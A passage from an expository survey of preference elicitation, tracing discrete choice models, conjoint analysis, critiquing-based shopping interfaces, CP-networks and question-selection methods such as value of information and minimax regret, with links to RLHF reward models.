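McFadden tested his approach on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers before BART opened and forecast that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later conceded in Access Magazine that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

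McFadden's interpretation removes the problem of the consistent chooser, provided that people differ from one another. However, a difference in scores then measures how unevenly the population divides, and is only weak evidence of how strongly anyone prefers one option. If everybody prefers A to B, even slightly, the best-fitting difference is infinite.

Pooling can also hide disagreement. In one of Bradley's examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets:

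| | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, times chosen out of 10 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge 2, times chosen out of 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Both, times chosen out of 20 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The pooled choices show no clear difference between the diets. But the first judge almost always rejected diet 1, and the second liked it best. If the judges had the same tastes, a disagreement this large would arise by chance only about once in 70 experiments. Thurstone had warned about groups divided in this way.

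### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Germán Rodríguez explains the standard counterexample. Half of a town's commuters take the train, and the other half divide equally between red buses and blue buses because they don't care about the colour. If the blue buses stopped running, their passengers would presumably switch to the red buses, and the train would keep its 50%. But Luce's formula preserves the 2-to-1 odds between train and red bus, so it predicts that 67% would take the train.

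The problem remains when people are asked only about pairs. Suppose commuters are evenly divided between the train and the blue bus, and the red bus is identical to the blue one except for slightly softer seats. Perhaps 95% would choose the red bus over the blue one. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, so it predicts that 95% would also choose the red bus over the train, although softer seats would persuade few train passengers to switch.

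Both predictions fail because the model assumes independent errors. If a commuter dislikes buses for reasons the analyst can't see, the resulting error is the same for both buses and cancels out when he compares them, so a trivial advantage can decide nearly every choice between them. Thurstone's full formula allows for shared errors through the correlation r, which the Bradley–Terry model leaves out.

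Later models put the correlation back in several ways:

- The nested logit groups similar options and allows their errors to move together. A commuter might choose between train and bus, taking into account which bus he would prefer.
- The multinomial probit uses normal errors with correlations. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a workable way to estimate one, after calling the independence property "quite unrealistic" in many situations.
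- The mixed logit applies the ordinary logit within each of many subpopulations and averages the results.

A mixed logit can predict that adding a second bus barely changes the train's share. Suppose half the commuters give the train 5 points and each bus 0, and the other half give each bus 5 points and the train 0. The train gets 50% of commuters when one bus runs and 49.5% when both do. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes.

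This flexibility requires more computation. In 1976 McFadden considered the correlated probit the most promising model but impractical for more than four options, because its probabilities required difficult integrals. Researchers later estimated these probabilities by simulation. To check whether the simple logit is good enough, Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed in 1984 to estimate it on the full menu and again on only some of the options. If independence holds, the two sets of estimates should not differ systematically.

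### Conjoint analysis

McFadden's early transport work relied on choices people had actually made, whereas market researchers used conjoint analysis, in which people rate, rank or choose between hypothetical products that the researchers design. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth showed how to design sets of choices for analysis with the logit model.

The score of each product is usually a weighted sum of its attributes. For flats it could be −a · minutes + b · square metres. Suppose a researcher asks a large group of tenants two questions:

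- The near flat (10 minutes, 15 square metres) or the far flat (40 minutes, 25 square metres)? 73% choose the near flat, so 30a − 10b = 1.
- A 20-minute walk with 15 square metres, or a 30-minute walk with 25? Only 27% choose the shorter walk, so 10a − 10b = −1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = 0.1 and then b = 0.2, so a square metre is worth two minutes of walking. If the tenants had answered more carelessly, both weights would have shrunk but their ratio would have stayed the same, which makes the ratio easier to compare between groups than the weights. The researcher can also predict choices between new flats. Tenants should choose a flat next to the office with 12 square metres over one 30 minutes away with 20 square metres 80% of the time.

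The choice of questions matters because either question alone would have left the trade-off undetermined. Records of past rentals may not include the needed comparison, but a researcher can invent flats to supply it. Asking people to choose between two flats would be wasted if one were both nearer and larger, since almost everyone would give the same answer. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that a Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of this kind can help statisticians find the best design.

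Each answer takes much less effort than one in a Keeney–Raiffa interview, because respondents don't have to name a midvalue or an exact point of indifference. But the researcher needs many answers, and the simple model yields one set of weights for the whole group. McFadden concluded from later experience that well-structured hypothetical choices greatly improve forecasts of demand for new kinds of product.

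### The reward model as a binary logit

In RLHF, a neural network called the reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to a prompt, and gives each answer a score r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives the standard reward model from the Bradley–Terry formula by writing each answer's strength as e^r. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

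−log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))].

The expression in square brackets is the probability the model assigns to the person's choice. Minimising the sum is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit, the two-option case of McFadden's model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out. The formula for the flats differs only in using a weighted sum of distance and size where the reward model uses a neural network.

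The reward model therefore has the same arbitrary zero point, with a separate one for each prompt. People compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to that prompt changes none of the predicted choices. We can't tell from the comparisons alone whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another.

Reward models also have far fewer repeated judgments to learn from. A chess player's rating is based on many games, and Thurstone wanted several hundred judgments of each pair. But *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that RLHF datasets contain about as many answers as comparisons, so a typical answer appears in only one or two comparisons. The network therefore has to estimate strength of preference from how people judged similar answers.

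## Interfaces for shoppers, 1990s to 2004 and after

A market researcher can spread questions over hundreds of respondents, but an online shop has to help one customer, who may leave after a few clicks and is unlikely to sit through Keeney and Raiffa's interview. Chen and Pu begin their 2004 survey with that interview, then turn to systems from the 1990s and early 2000s. The designers of these systems wanted to help a person find a good item with little effort, rather than elicit the whole value function.

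Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) made this aim measurable in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*. A person's target is the option she would choose if she looked through the entire catalogue. Decision accuracy is the percentage of users who find their target with the tool, and effort is the time or number of rounds they need.

When a system asks fewer questions, it collects less information about the customer, and the designer has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Chen and Pu group the methods by the kind of assumption. Most systems use an assumption about the structure of preferences, usually that each attribute adds to the score separately. A customer who wants a light camera then needs to say so only once, whatever the price or the zoom. Other systems use the assumption that she resembles earlier customers, and fill the gaps with what those customers wanted.

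### Tweaks and stored preferences

Robin Burke and his colleagues built a family of systems called FindMe in the 1990s. One of them, Entree, recommended restaurants in Chicago and let diners express their preferences without assigning values to them. A diner starts by naming a restaurant she likes, such as Chinois on Main in Los Angeles. Entree suggests Yoshi's Cafe, which also combines Asian and French cooking. If she clicks "Less $$", it suggests Lulu's, a cheaper Asian restaurant.

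The designer has already done that work for the diner. For restaurants, the designer lists the goals (cuisine, price, quality, atmosphere), writes a measure of similarity for each, and ranks the goals by priority. The program then searches the database for restaurants that match on every goal, with the tweak as the most important condition. If it finds too few, it drops the lowest-priority condition and searches again. It sorts the results by the most important goal, then sorts the best of those by the next goal. The diner doesn't have to state any weights because the order of priorities replaces them.

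A tweak applies only to the item on the screen, and this can trap the user. Viappiani and colleagues show how with a student who is looking for a place to live:

| Flat | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
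| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

A shopper looking for a flat asks for the lowest rent. She would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes away but hasn't said so, and flat 4 is her best compromise. The system shows her flat 1. She objects to the furniture and gets flat 3. She then asks for something within ten minutes and gets flat 7, the most similar flat that qualifies. It is too expensive, so she clicks "cheaper" and gets flat 3 again. She can repeat the last two steps indefinitely without seeing flat 4. If the system instead adds each critique to a stored list of preferences, it still shows her flat 3 after her first objection, but it shows her flat 4 when she asks for something within ten minutes.

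The Automated Travel Assistant, a flight finder from 1997, kept such a list. It represented each preference as a soft constraint C, a function that gives 0 to a trip that satisfies the preference fully, 1 to a trip that fails it completely, and something in between to the rest. The error of a trip is the weighted sum

E = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ,

and the trip with the smallest error comes first. This is an additive value function turned upside down, so it depends on the same independence condition.

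Suppose a traveller gives price a weight of 0.7 and stops a weight of 0.3. A cheap trip with one stop scores 0.2 on price and 0.5 on stops, for an error of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. A more expensive non-stop flight scores 0.5 and 0, for an error of 0.35. After seeing both, she decides she minds the stop more than she thought and doubles its weight to 0.6. The error of the one-stop trip rises to 0.44, so the non-stop flight now ranks higher.

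She could begin with just two cities and approximate dates, because the system assumed until she said otherwise that she preferred low fares, few stops and few different airlines. It then showed her five trips. Three came from the top of the ranking, excluding any dominated trip, meaning one that another trip matched on every preference and beat on at least one. These three also had to differ significantly, so the program added up the weighted differences between each pair and compared the total with a threshold. The last two were the cheapest trip and the best non-stop trip. Dennis and Healey (2005) explain in *A Survey of Preference Elicitation* that such extremes show the traveller the range available and tend to reveal how she weighs one attribute against another.

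Apt Decision, an agent for finding apartments to rent, let users see and edit its profile of their preferences. A renter entered the city, the price and the number of bedrooms, and the agent displayed sample apartments. She could drag any feature of an apartment into a profile with twelve slots, six for features she wanted and six for features she wanted to avoid, with each group ranked by importance. She could also choose between two of the samples. The agent then looked for features that only the chosen apartment had and added any new ones to the least important end of the profile.

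Such an inference can easily be wrong. If she chose an apartment because it was near a park, and it also had a balcony, the agent would still add the balcony to her profile. But the profile was always on the screen, so she could correct the mistake at once. Chen and Pu consider this an important advantage of the agent. She could also save the profile and take it to a human estate agent.

### Asking and showing

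ExpertClerk imitated a shop assistant and was an early version of the interviews that language models now conduct. While too many goods matched the shopper's request, it asked the question with the highest information gain. Once the number of matches fell below a set limit, it stopped asking and showed the shopper three items. The first was closest to the centre of the remaining goods, the second was farthest from the centre, and the third was farthest from the second. It also explained how the items differed, for example that one cost twice as much because it was silk and the other two were polyester. The shopper could then reject an item for a specific reason, such as being too dark.

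Showing people options instead of asking them questions can help because, when a question doesn't fit what they want, they answer with whatever they think will get it for them. Ralph Keeney called such substitutes means objectives. A letting site might ask the student whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference among these, but she may say "apartment" because she wants an unfurnished place and apartments are usually unfurnished. The site will then steer her towards flat 3 or flat 7 and away from flat 4. Dennis and Healey give the example of a traveller with $300 for a return trip to New York. Asked for his limit on the outward flight, he says $150. This rules out a $200 flight there with a $75 flight back, although the $275 total is within his budget.

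Needs-oriented questions, such as what a buyer wants to photograph, avoid this problem for novices, but the system eventually has to get to features. Markus Stolze and his colleagues tried to lead customers from needs to features with a design called the Teaching Salesman, which scored cameras using a tree with uses, such as baby pictures, at the top. The score for a use was a weighted sum of feature scores, and each feature score was a weighted sum of utilities for attributes such as pixel resolution and weight. A customer who wondered why a camera did well for baby pictures could follow the branches down to the attributes responsible, and then adjust the features herself. The question about uses is easy to answer, but turning the answer into scores still requires someone to judge how much each feature matters for photographing a baby, which a novice can't do.

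### Why examples help

People often find it hard to describe their preferences in detail, but Dennis and Healey note that they are very good at recognising violations of them. The student may not think to list "unfurnished" as a requirement until she sees a room full of someone else's furniture and realises that she minds.

However, shoppers can only react to differences they see. Viappiani and colleagues describe a buyer who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches all weigh around 3 kilograms, so he may never learn that lighter ones exist or mention weight. He stops when he can't think of an improvement, even though the catalogue contains a better laptop.

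Their remedy is to show suggestions next to the best matches. A suggestion is an option that isn't the best under the preferences stated so far but has a good chance of becoming the best if the user states one more. Being different isn't enough. Flat 5 differs from flat 1 in every attribute, but it is a poor suggestion because cheaper flats share its features. Flat 3 is also an unfurnished apartment, and flat 2 is just as far away.

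Flat 4 is a better suggestion. Only flats 1 and 2 are cheaper, so it needs one further preference on which it beats both. Viappiani and colleagues put the chance that a preference about type would favour it at 0.5, and the same for a preference about furniture. For distance, they imagine that the student sets a limit at random in the range from 2 to 32 minutes. Flat 4 is 5 minutes away and the nearer of its two rivals is 17, so the limit falls between them with probability 12/30 = 0.4. They halve this to 0.2 because she might want to live further away instead. If there is an even chance that she has a hidden preference about each attribute, the probability that at least one of them puts flat 4 in contention is

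1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49.

Flat 3 gets 0.45, and none of the others gets more than 0.13.

### What the user studies found

Viappiani and colleagues tested suggestions with FlatFinder, a website for student housing in Lausanne. One version showed six matching flats, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Users could critique the flats in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the suggestions. Among 63 people who used the public site, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't. Both groups went through about three rounds.

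The public site couldn't show whether anyone had found the right flat. In a supervised study, 40 students therefore used both versions and then looked through all 100 flats to identify their real favourite. Half of them began with the version without suggestions. The table gives the share whose choice was their favourite:

| Order of the versions | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
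| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The paper's headline 78% improvement is the rise from 45% to 80%. The 80% came from the students' second search, so a fairer comparison is between the two groups' first attempts, 45% and 72%. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a second search without suggestions didn't help the other group. Stating more preferences seems to have helped. Among students who missed their favourite the first time, 83% of those who stated more preferences on the second attempt found it, compared with 45% of the rest. The first group also chose slightly more expensive flats once they had suggestions, averaging 613 francs instead of 587. Viappiani and colleagues think the students discovered features they were willing to pay for.

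Pu, Chen and Kumar (2008), in *Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments*, tested critiquing by asking 22 people to search sets of 50 flats, once with a sortable list and once with an interface that showed seven flats at a time. The latter let users tick "bigger area" and mark other attributes they would compromise on. Each participant picked a favourite flat and then looked for specified alternatives to it, such as one about 100 francs cheaper that was worse on no more than two attributes.

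People took an average of 48 seconds over the harder trade-offs with critiquing and 66 seconds with the list. They also made half as many errors with critiquing, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. On simpler trade-offs they were about equally fast with both, but made 0.4 errors in two questions with critiquing and 1.2 with the list. The time they took to pick a favourite did not differ reliably. Since the assigned tasks closely matched the tick boxes, the experiment shows that critiquing helps people carry out a trade-off they already have in mind, but not that they ended up with a flat they liked better.

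However, more participants felt confident with the list, and ten of the 22 preferred it. Some complained that the search engine "hides something from me". Pu and colleagues therefore designed a display that showed all 50 flats, with the seven recommended ones in larger type. In a second study, with 20 people, average confidence rose from about 88% to 94%. Only one participant spent any time on the flats in small type, so people apparently cared more about knowing the other flats were there than about reading about them.

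Other researchers tried to save shoppers effort by writing the critiques for them. A compound critique such as "Different Manufacturer, Lower Processor Speed, and Cheaper" covers several attributes at once and shows the shopper which of them go together in the remaining stock. Chen and Pu, in *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems*, cite a trial in which people who actively used compound critiques needed an average of 6 rounds instead of 29. They object that the method selects critiques by how many products fit them and ignores whether the shopper would want any of those products. In their own study, with 44 users, critiques based on the shopper's stated preferences saved time and clicks.

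A session may be short only because the shopper settled for something sooner. Chen and Pu, in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, also measured accuracy, and found that people made better choices with less mental effort when they composed their own critiques. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* reports that users were most confident when the two kinds of critique were combined, and that they chose more accurately when they could critique any of several items instead of just one. Most of this evidence comes from the researchers who designed the interfaces, and the participants in the two apartment experiments were mostly students and university staff.

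### When one preference depends on another

Adding up separate scores fails when the value of one attribute depends on another, as it did for the renter who wanted a kitchen in a small flat but a bathroom in a larger one. Boutilier and his colleagues developed conditional preference networks, or CP-networks, for such cases. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect how she ranks its options. A table then lists her ranking for each combination of values of the attributes she named.

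In Chen and Pu's example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. He wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. The network has one node for soup and one for wine, with an arrow from soup to wine. Each statement compares two dinners that differ in only one respect:

- Fish soup with white wine is better than fish soup with red.
- Fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with red.
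- Vegetable soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with white.

Together, these comparisons rank all four dinners. Adding up separate scores could not produce this ranking, because white wine would have to score higher than red for the first comparison and lower for the third.

Three short statements are enough here, but a CP-network can't always rank two options. If a tenant says only that nearer is better and larger is better, the network can't rank a small flat nearby against a large one far away. It can show that this information is missing, and the system can then ask her about it. But the network contains no numbers, so it can't record how much space a shorter walk is worth to her. Boutilier and his colleagues later added utilities to the tables and called the result UCP-networks. When Chen and Pu wrote their survey, nobody had designed a concrete way for users to build a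 CP-network through an interface.

### Borrowing preferences from other people

A designer who doesn't want to assume any structure can use other users' preferences instead. An analyst first elicits complete preferences from a number of people, using long, reliable methods, and sorts these people into clusters. A new user then answers just enough questions for the system to find the cluster she probably belongs to, and the system adjusts that cluster's preferences to fit her.

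The Video Advisor worked similarly. A new user listed some films he particularly liked and some he disliked. If he liked a film, the system assumed he would like any other with the same combination of cast, director and genre. It then found the existing user with the closest preferences and used that user's preferences to fill in the missing ones.

The result depends on how the designer measures closeness. One measure that Vu Ha and Peter Haddawy studied for this purpose is Spearman's footrule, which adds up how far each item moves between two rankings. If the newcomer ranks three films A, B, C, the system would copy from someone who ranks them B, A, C, at a distance of 2, rather than from someone who ranks them C, B, A, at a distance of 4.

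Collaborative filtering doesn't need anyone's complete preferences, because sites such as MovieLens match each newcomer with a group of users by their ratings alone. But the method can't recommend a film that nobody in the group has rated, and it doesn't directly use a film's genre, length or cast. Chen and Pu add that its measures of similarity weren't justified by decision theory. According to Pu and colleagues, people accept such recommendations for films and books, but are much less willing to when a purchase carries a high financial or emotional risk.

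Chen and Pu also have a more fundamental objection to copying preferences from similar users. Psychologists had argued that people work out what they want while choosing. If so, a system that fills in most of the answers cuts that process short, and the person is unlikely to understand or accept the recommendation. Their survey includes no experiment to support this, but the FlatFinder results are consistent with it, since students who stated more of their own preferences were more likely to find their favourite flat.

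Chen and Pu end with the challenge of eliciting preferences without assumptions about their structure or help from other users' preferences, which no system had yet managed. Taken literally, this is probably impossible. A system can't infer the tenant's opinion of one flat from her opinion of another unless something connects the two, so without any such connection it would have to ask her about every flat. A designer can still choose weaker assumptions. The reward models used in RLHF rely on both structural assumptions and other people's preferences, since they generalise between similar answers and usually pool many people's judgements.

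### From critiques to comparisons

Comparison-based learning kept a central feature of these interfaces by having people react to concrete examples instead of stating weights. But the only reaction it records is a choice. Suppose a renter prefers an unfurnished flat near her office to a cheaper, furnished one further out. Her choice shows that she finds the first better overall, but not whether she chose it because it is closer or because it is unfurnished. If she had said "too far" about the second flat, that would have identified distance as the attribute to change, though not how much more rent she would pay to live closer.

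Asking for a choice without a critique has an advantage when the options have no list of attributes. A letting site can act on a critique such as "closer" immediately because its database holds the rent, size and location of every flat. Essays and robot movements have no comparable database entry, but a person can still choose between two essays.

A standard reward model has no editable profile. Apt Decision also drew conclusions from choices between two examples, but it showed those conclusions to the renter, who could move the balcony to a less important slot. If people comparing essays tend to pick the longer one because it is also more accurate, a neural network trained on their choices may learn to reward length. Its weights aren't labelled with terms such as "length", so the people who made the choices can't find and correct the mistake there. The developers have to notice the problem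 in the scores or in the trained system's behaviour, then collect comparisons in which the shorter essay is more accurate.

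## Choosing the next question, 1998–2010

Keeney and Raiffa's interview covers every attribute, but a letting site that has to recommend one flat can skip any question that couldn't change its recommendation. From the late 1990s, AI researchers turned this observation into a procedure. The system estimates how much each possible question would improve the decision, asks the most valuable one, and stops when no question would help enough to justify asking it.

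### What a question is worth

Suppose only two flats are on the market. Flat A is known to have a utility of 0.4 for the tenant. Flat B's utility is unknown, so the site treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives B an expected utility of 0.5. The site should therefore recommend B if it asks no questions.

It could first ask whether B is worth at least 0.5 to her. If she says yes, B is worth 0.75 on average and she should take it. If she says no, B is worth only 0.25 on average and she should take A. Both answers are equally likely, so her expected utility after the question is

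0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575.

The expected value of information is the increase in expected utility, 0.575 − 0.5 = 0.075. If the site instead asks whether B is worth at least 0.4, she says yes with probability 0.6, in which case B is worth 0.7 on average. Her expected utility becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, so this question is worth 0.08. Learning B's exact utility would be worth no more, because the decision depends only on whether B is better than A.

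Information gain puts the two questions in the opposite order. It measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the utilities, whether or not the decision depends on them. If the tenant makes no mistakes, a yes-or-no question yields one bit when both answers are equally likely, and less when one is more likely. The difference between the two measures is greatest for an option that can't win. Suppose there is a third flat, C, with a utility somewhere between 0 and 0.3:

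| Question | Information gain | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Is B worth at least 0.5? | 1 bit | 0.075 |
| Is B worth at least 0.4? | 0.97 bits | 0.08 |
| Is C worth at least 0.15? | 1 bit | 0 |

ExpertClerk, which imitated a shop assistant, chose its questions by information gain. This makes sense if the designer doesn't know which decisions the answers will serve, because the expected value of information can only be calculated for a known set of options. For example, if flats A and B are both rented tomorrow, and C has to compete with a new flat worth 0.15, the question about C turns out to have been a good one.

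### A shorter interview about prenatal tests

Medical decisions were an early application. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998), in *Utility elicitation as a classification problem*, matched each new patient to a group of similar earlier patients, as some shopping systems did with their users. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, replaced the groups with a probability distribution. They treated a new patient's utility for each outcome as a random variable and estimated its distribution from the utilities of earlier patients. Their program repeats four steps:

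1. Find the best decision under the current distribution.
2. Estimate the patient's expected loss if the interview stopped now, and stop if it is below a set threshold.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest expected value of information.
4. Update the distribution with her answer.

To estimate the loss, the program draws many utility functions from the distribution, finds the best decision for each, and averages how much worse its recommendation would do. In the two-flat example, B is worse than A with probability 0.4, and when it is worse, the average difference is 0.2, so recommending B without asking has an expected loss of 0.08. If the threshold were 0.1, the site would recommend B without asking a question.

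Each question is a standard gamble with fixed odds. The program doesn't keep adjusting the odds until the patient is indifferent, and it may move to a different outcome after one answer. It could choose any odds, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable odds always lie at a point where two decisions tie. This is why 0.4 was the best threshold for flat B.

They tested the program on a decision about prenatal diagnosis. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for Down's syndrome or neither, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests can cause a miscarriage, and the earlier, more accurate test carries the higher risk. Clinicians had often applied a single utility function to all patients, which led them to recommend testing to every woman over 35. But in the model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child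 with Down's syndrome.

An earlier study had recorded the utility functions of 51 pregnant women. The model had 108 outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues divided the women into five groups, estimated the distribution from four of them, and ran the program on the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. They did this for every possible age of the mother, which is why the averages below are ranges:

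| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Most of these questions would also have been easy to answer. The odds in the first question were on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, and those in the third were still 0.13 away.

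But no woman sat through the shortened interview. The program took its answers from the stored utilities, so nobody hesitated or made a mistake. Those utilities may themselves contain errors like the ones Lenert and colleagues found, which were larger than the average losses in the table. With only 51 women, the researchers also couldn't estimate how utilities for different outcomes are correlated, so they treated them as independent. A woman who dreads one outcome involving a miscarriage probably dreads the others too, so a larger database might have shortened the interview further by letting the program use one answer to predict others.

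The largest losses show a weakness in the stopping rule. The program stops when the average loss over its distribution is small, so a woman with unusual preferences can lose far more than the threshold.

### Planning several questions ahead

This program evaluates each question as if it were the last, and Boutilier showed that it can therefore stop too early. In his example, which also uses flats, six districts form a ring around a city, and each tenant likes two neighbouring districts. She values a flat in either of them at 0.95 and a flat in any other district at 0.05. The site has no information about which pair she likes, and all six pairs are equally likely. Each pair has its own waiting list, which leads to a flat in one district or the other with equal probability. She can instead take a guaranteed flat in the suburbs, which every tenant values at 0.75.

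A waiting list is worth 0.95 to her if she likes both of its districts, 0.5 if she likes one, and 0.05 if she likes neither. The average is 0.35, so the site should recommend the suburb unless it learns more. If the site asks whether she likes the first district and she says yes, two pairs remain possible, and the best waiting list is worth (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725. If she says no, four pairs remain, and the best list is worth only 0.5. The suburb is the better recommendation in both cases, so the question has no value by itself. The same is true of the other five districts, so a program that looks only one step ahead does not ask any questions.

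Two or three questions would identify her pair and raise her utility from 0.75 to 0.95. Even if the time and effort of answering each question lowered her utility by 0.02, she would be about 0.15 better off on average.

To take such sequences into account, Boutilier treated the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The hidden state is the tenant's utility function, which never changes. At each step the system either asks a question, at a cost, or makes a decision, which ends the process. If P is the system's current distribution over utility functions, the value of being in that position is the larger of two quantities:

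- the expected utility of the best decision, EU(d, P)
- the value of the best question, −c(q) + Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r), summed over the answers r.

Here c(q) is the cost of question q, and V(P_r) is the value of the system's position after answer r. (Boutilier also discounts later steps.) V(P_r) includes the potential gain from further questions, so a question can be worth asking because of the questions it leads to. The system stops asking and makes a decision when doing so has a higher expected value than asking another question.

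The formula also accounts for mistaken answers. If the tenant answers wrongly 10% of the time, the value of asking whether flat B is worth at least 0.4 falls from 0.08 to about 0.054. A site that counts the burden of asking a question as 0.06 should therefore ask a reliable tenant but not one who makes mistakes this often.

The formula is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible distributions and questions. Boutilier approximated the value of each question with a quadratic function. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the computer took more than three hours to prepare, then could choose a question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was so loose that the system often went in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, still described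 the full calculation as impractical for all but trivial problems. Most systems continue to look only one question ahead.

### Deciding without a prior

A new letting site has no earlier tenants from whom to estimate a distribution. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, proposed a method that needs only the set U of utility functions that fit the person's answers so far. For each option x, the system works out the most she could lose by taking it instead of the best option x′:

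MR(x) = the maximum of u(x′) − u(x), over every u in U and every available x′.

It then recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. The tenant's regret from choosing flat A could reach 0.6, if B turns out to be worth 1. Her regret from choosing flat B could reach only 0.4, if B turns out to be worth nothing, so the site should recommend B.

The same number can be used to choose the next question. Asking whether B is worth at least 0.4 reduces the possible loss to zero, whatever she answers. If the threshold is 0.5 instead and she says no, B could still be worth up to 0.5, so she could lose 0.1 by taking A. Asking about C leaves the possible loss at 0.4. This ranks the three questions in the same order as the expected value of information does, but without using probabilities.

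Market researchers were also narrowing down sets of possible utilities, using polyhedral methods. Each comparison a tenant answers cuts off one side of the region of weights she might have. These methods choose questions that shrink the remaining region as quickly as possible. Boutilier and colleagues tested a simple version that always asks about the utility with the widest range and splits that range in half. This strategy guarantees steady progress, but it can waste questions on combinations of features that no available product has.

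Their preferred strategy takes the current recommendation and the rival that could beat it by the most, then asks about whichever utility in those two options is most uncertain. In a car rental problem with 150 unknown utility values, simulated customers could at first lose up to 18% of the best possible utility. This maximum loss fell below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. In a property search, the maximum loss fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Asking questions that halved the widest range of possible utility values worked much less well in the car rental problem.

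The computer must find the worst case among all combinations of products and utility functions. It starts with a few cases, finds the best recommendation for those, adds the most damaging case it left out, and repeats. On random problems with 30 attributes, it needed an average of 47 cases out of 2.8 × 10¹⁶. For the cars, the full calculation took 83 seconds per question, but stopping it after five seconds produced questions almost as good.

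Boutilier and colleagues accept that someone hiring a car for the weekend won't answer 80 questions, but they consider such long interviews reasonable for expensive purchases with many options. They made the problem large to test the computation. They also suggested, but did not test, a version with comparison queries, in which the person chooses between the current recommendation and the alternative that might improve on it most.

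### Auctions and query learning

Partial information can also settle a decision that involves several people. An auctioneer dividing 30 items between two bidders could ask each of them about more than a billion bundles. In an example from *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, one bidder is a collector who would pay $100 for the complete set but at most $50 if anything is missing. The other would pay at most $50 for everything. Any split is therefore worth at most $100 in total, so the auctioneer can do no better than give everything to the collector. If adding items never lowers a bundle's value, the auctioneer can establish this with 32 questions, by asking the collector to price the complete set and the 30 sets with one item missing, and the other bidder to price the complete set.

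The paper relates this to query learning, a branch of theory in which a program identifies an unknown function by querying its value at chosen points. "How much would you pay for this bundle?" is such a query. But the auctioneer only wants to find the best division, whereas the goal in query learning is to identify the whole function.

This can greatly affect the number of questions needed. Suppose a buyer choosing from 30 pairs of shoes would pay $1 for any bundle that contains a matching pair. She would also pay $1 for one particular collection of 30 odd shoes, one from each pair. A program that must learn her preferences exactly has to find that collection, which takes more than 500 million questions on average. But to divide the shoes between two such buyers, the auctioneer needs a number of questions that grows only polynomially with the number of shoes. However, the paper also constructs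 preferences with short descriptions for which even finding the best division takes exponentially many questions.

### Wrong priors, cautious bounds and mistaken answers

The Bayesian and worst-case methods can disagree about what to recommend. Suppose 90% of earlier tenants valued flat B at 0.2 and the other 10% valued it at 0.9. A Bayesian site gives B an expected utility of 0.27 and recommends A. A worst-case site, which uses only the range of possible values for B, 0 to 1, still recommends B. If the new tenant resembles the earlier ones, she loses 0.18 on average by taking B, compared with 0.05 by taking A.

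So a worst-case method can give poor advice by guarding against unlikely losses. But the Bayesian site's advice is only as reliable as its records. If most of the earlier tenants were students and the new one has three children, the 90% may not apply to her. Boutilier and colleagues also argue that a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average is "cold comfort" to a person for whom it is far from the best. They report that some corporate buyers objected to automated elicitation because they wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might forgo.

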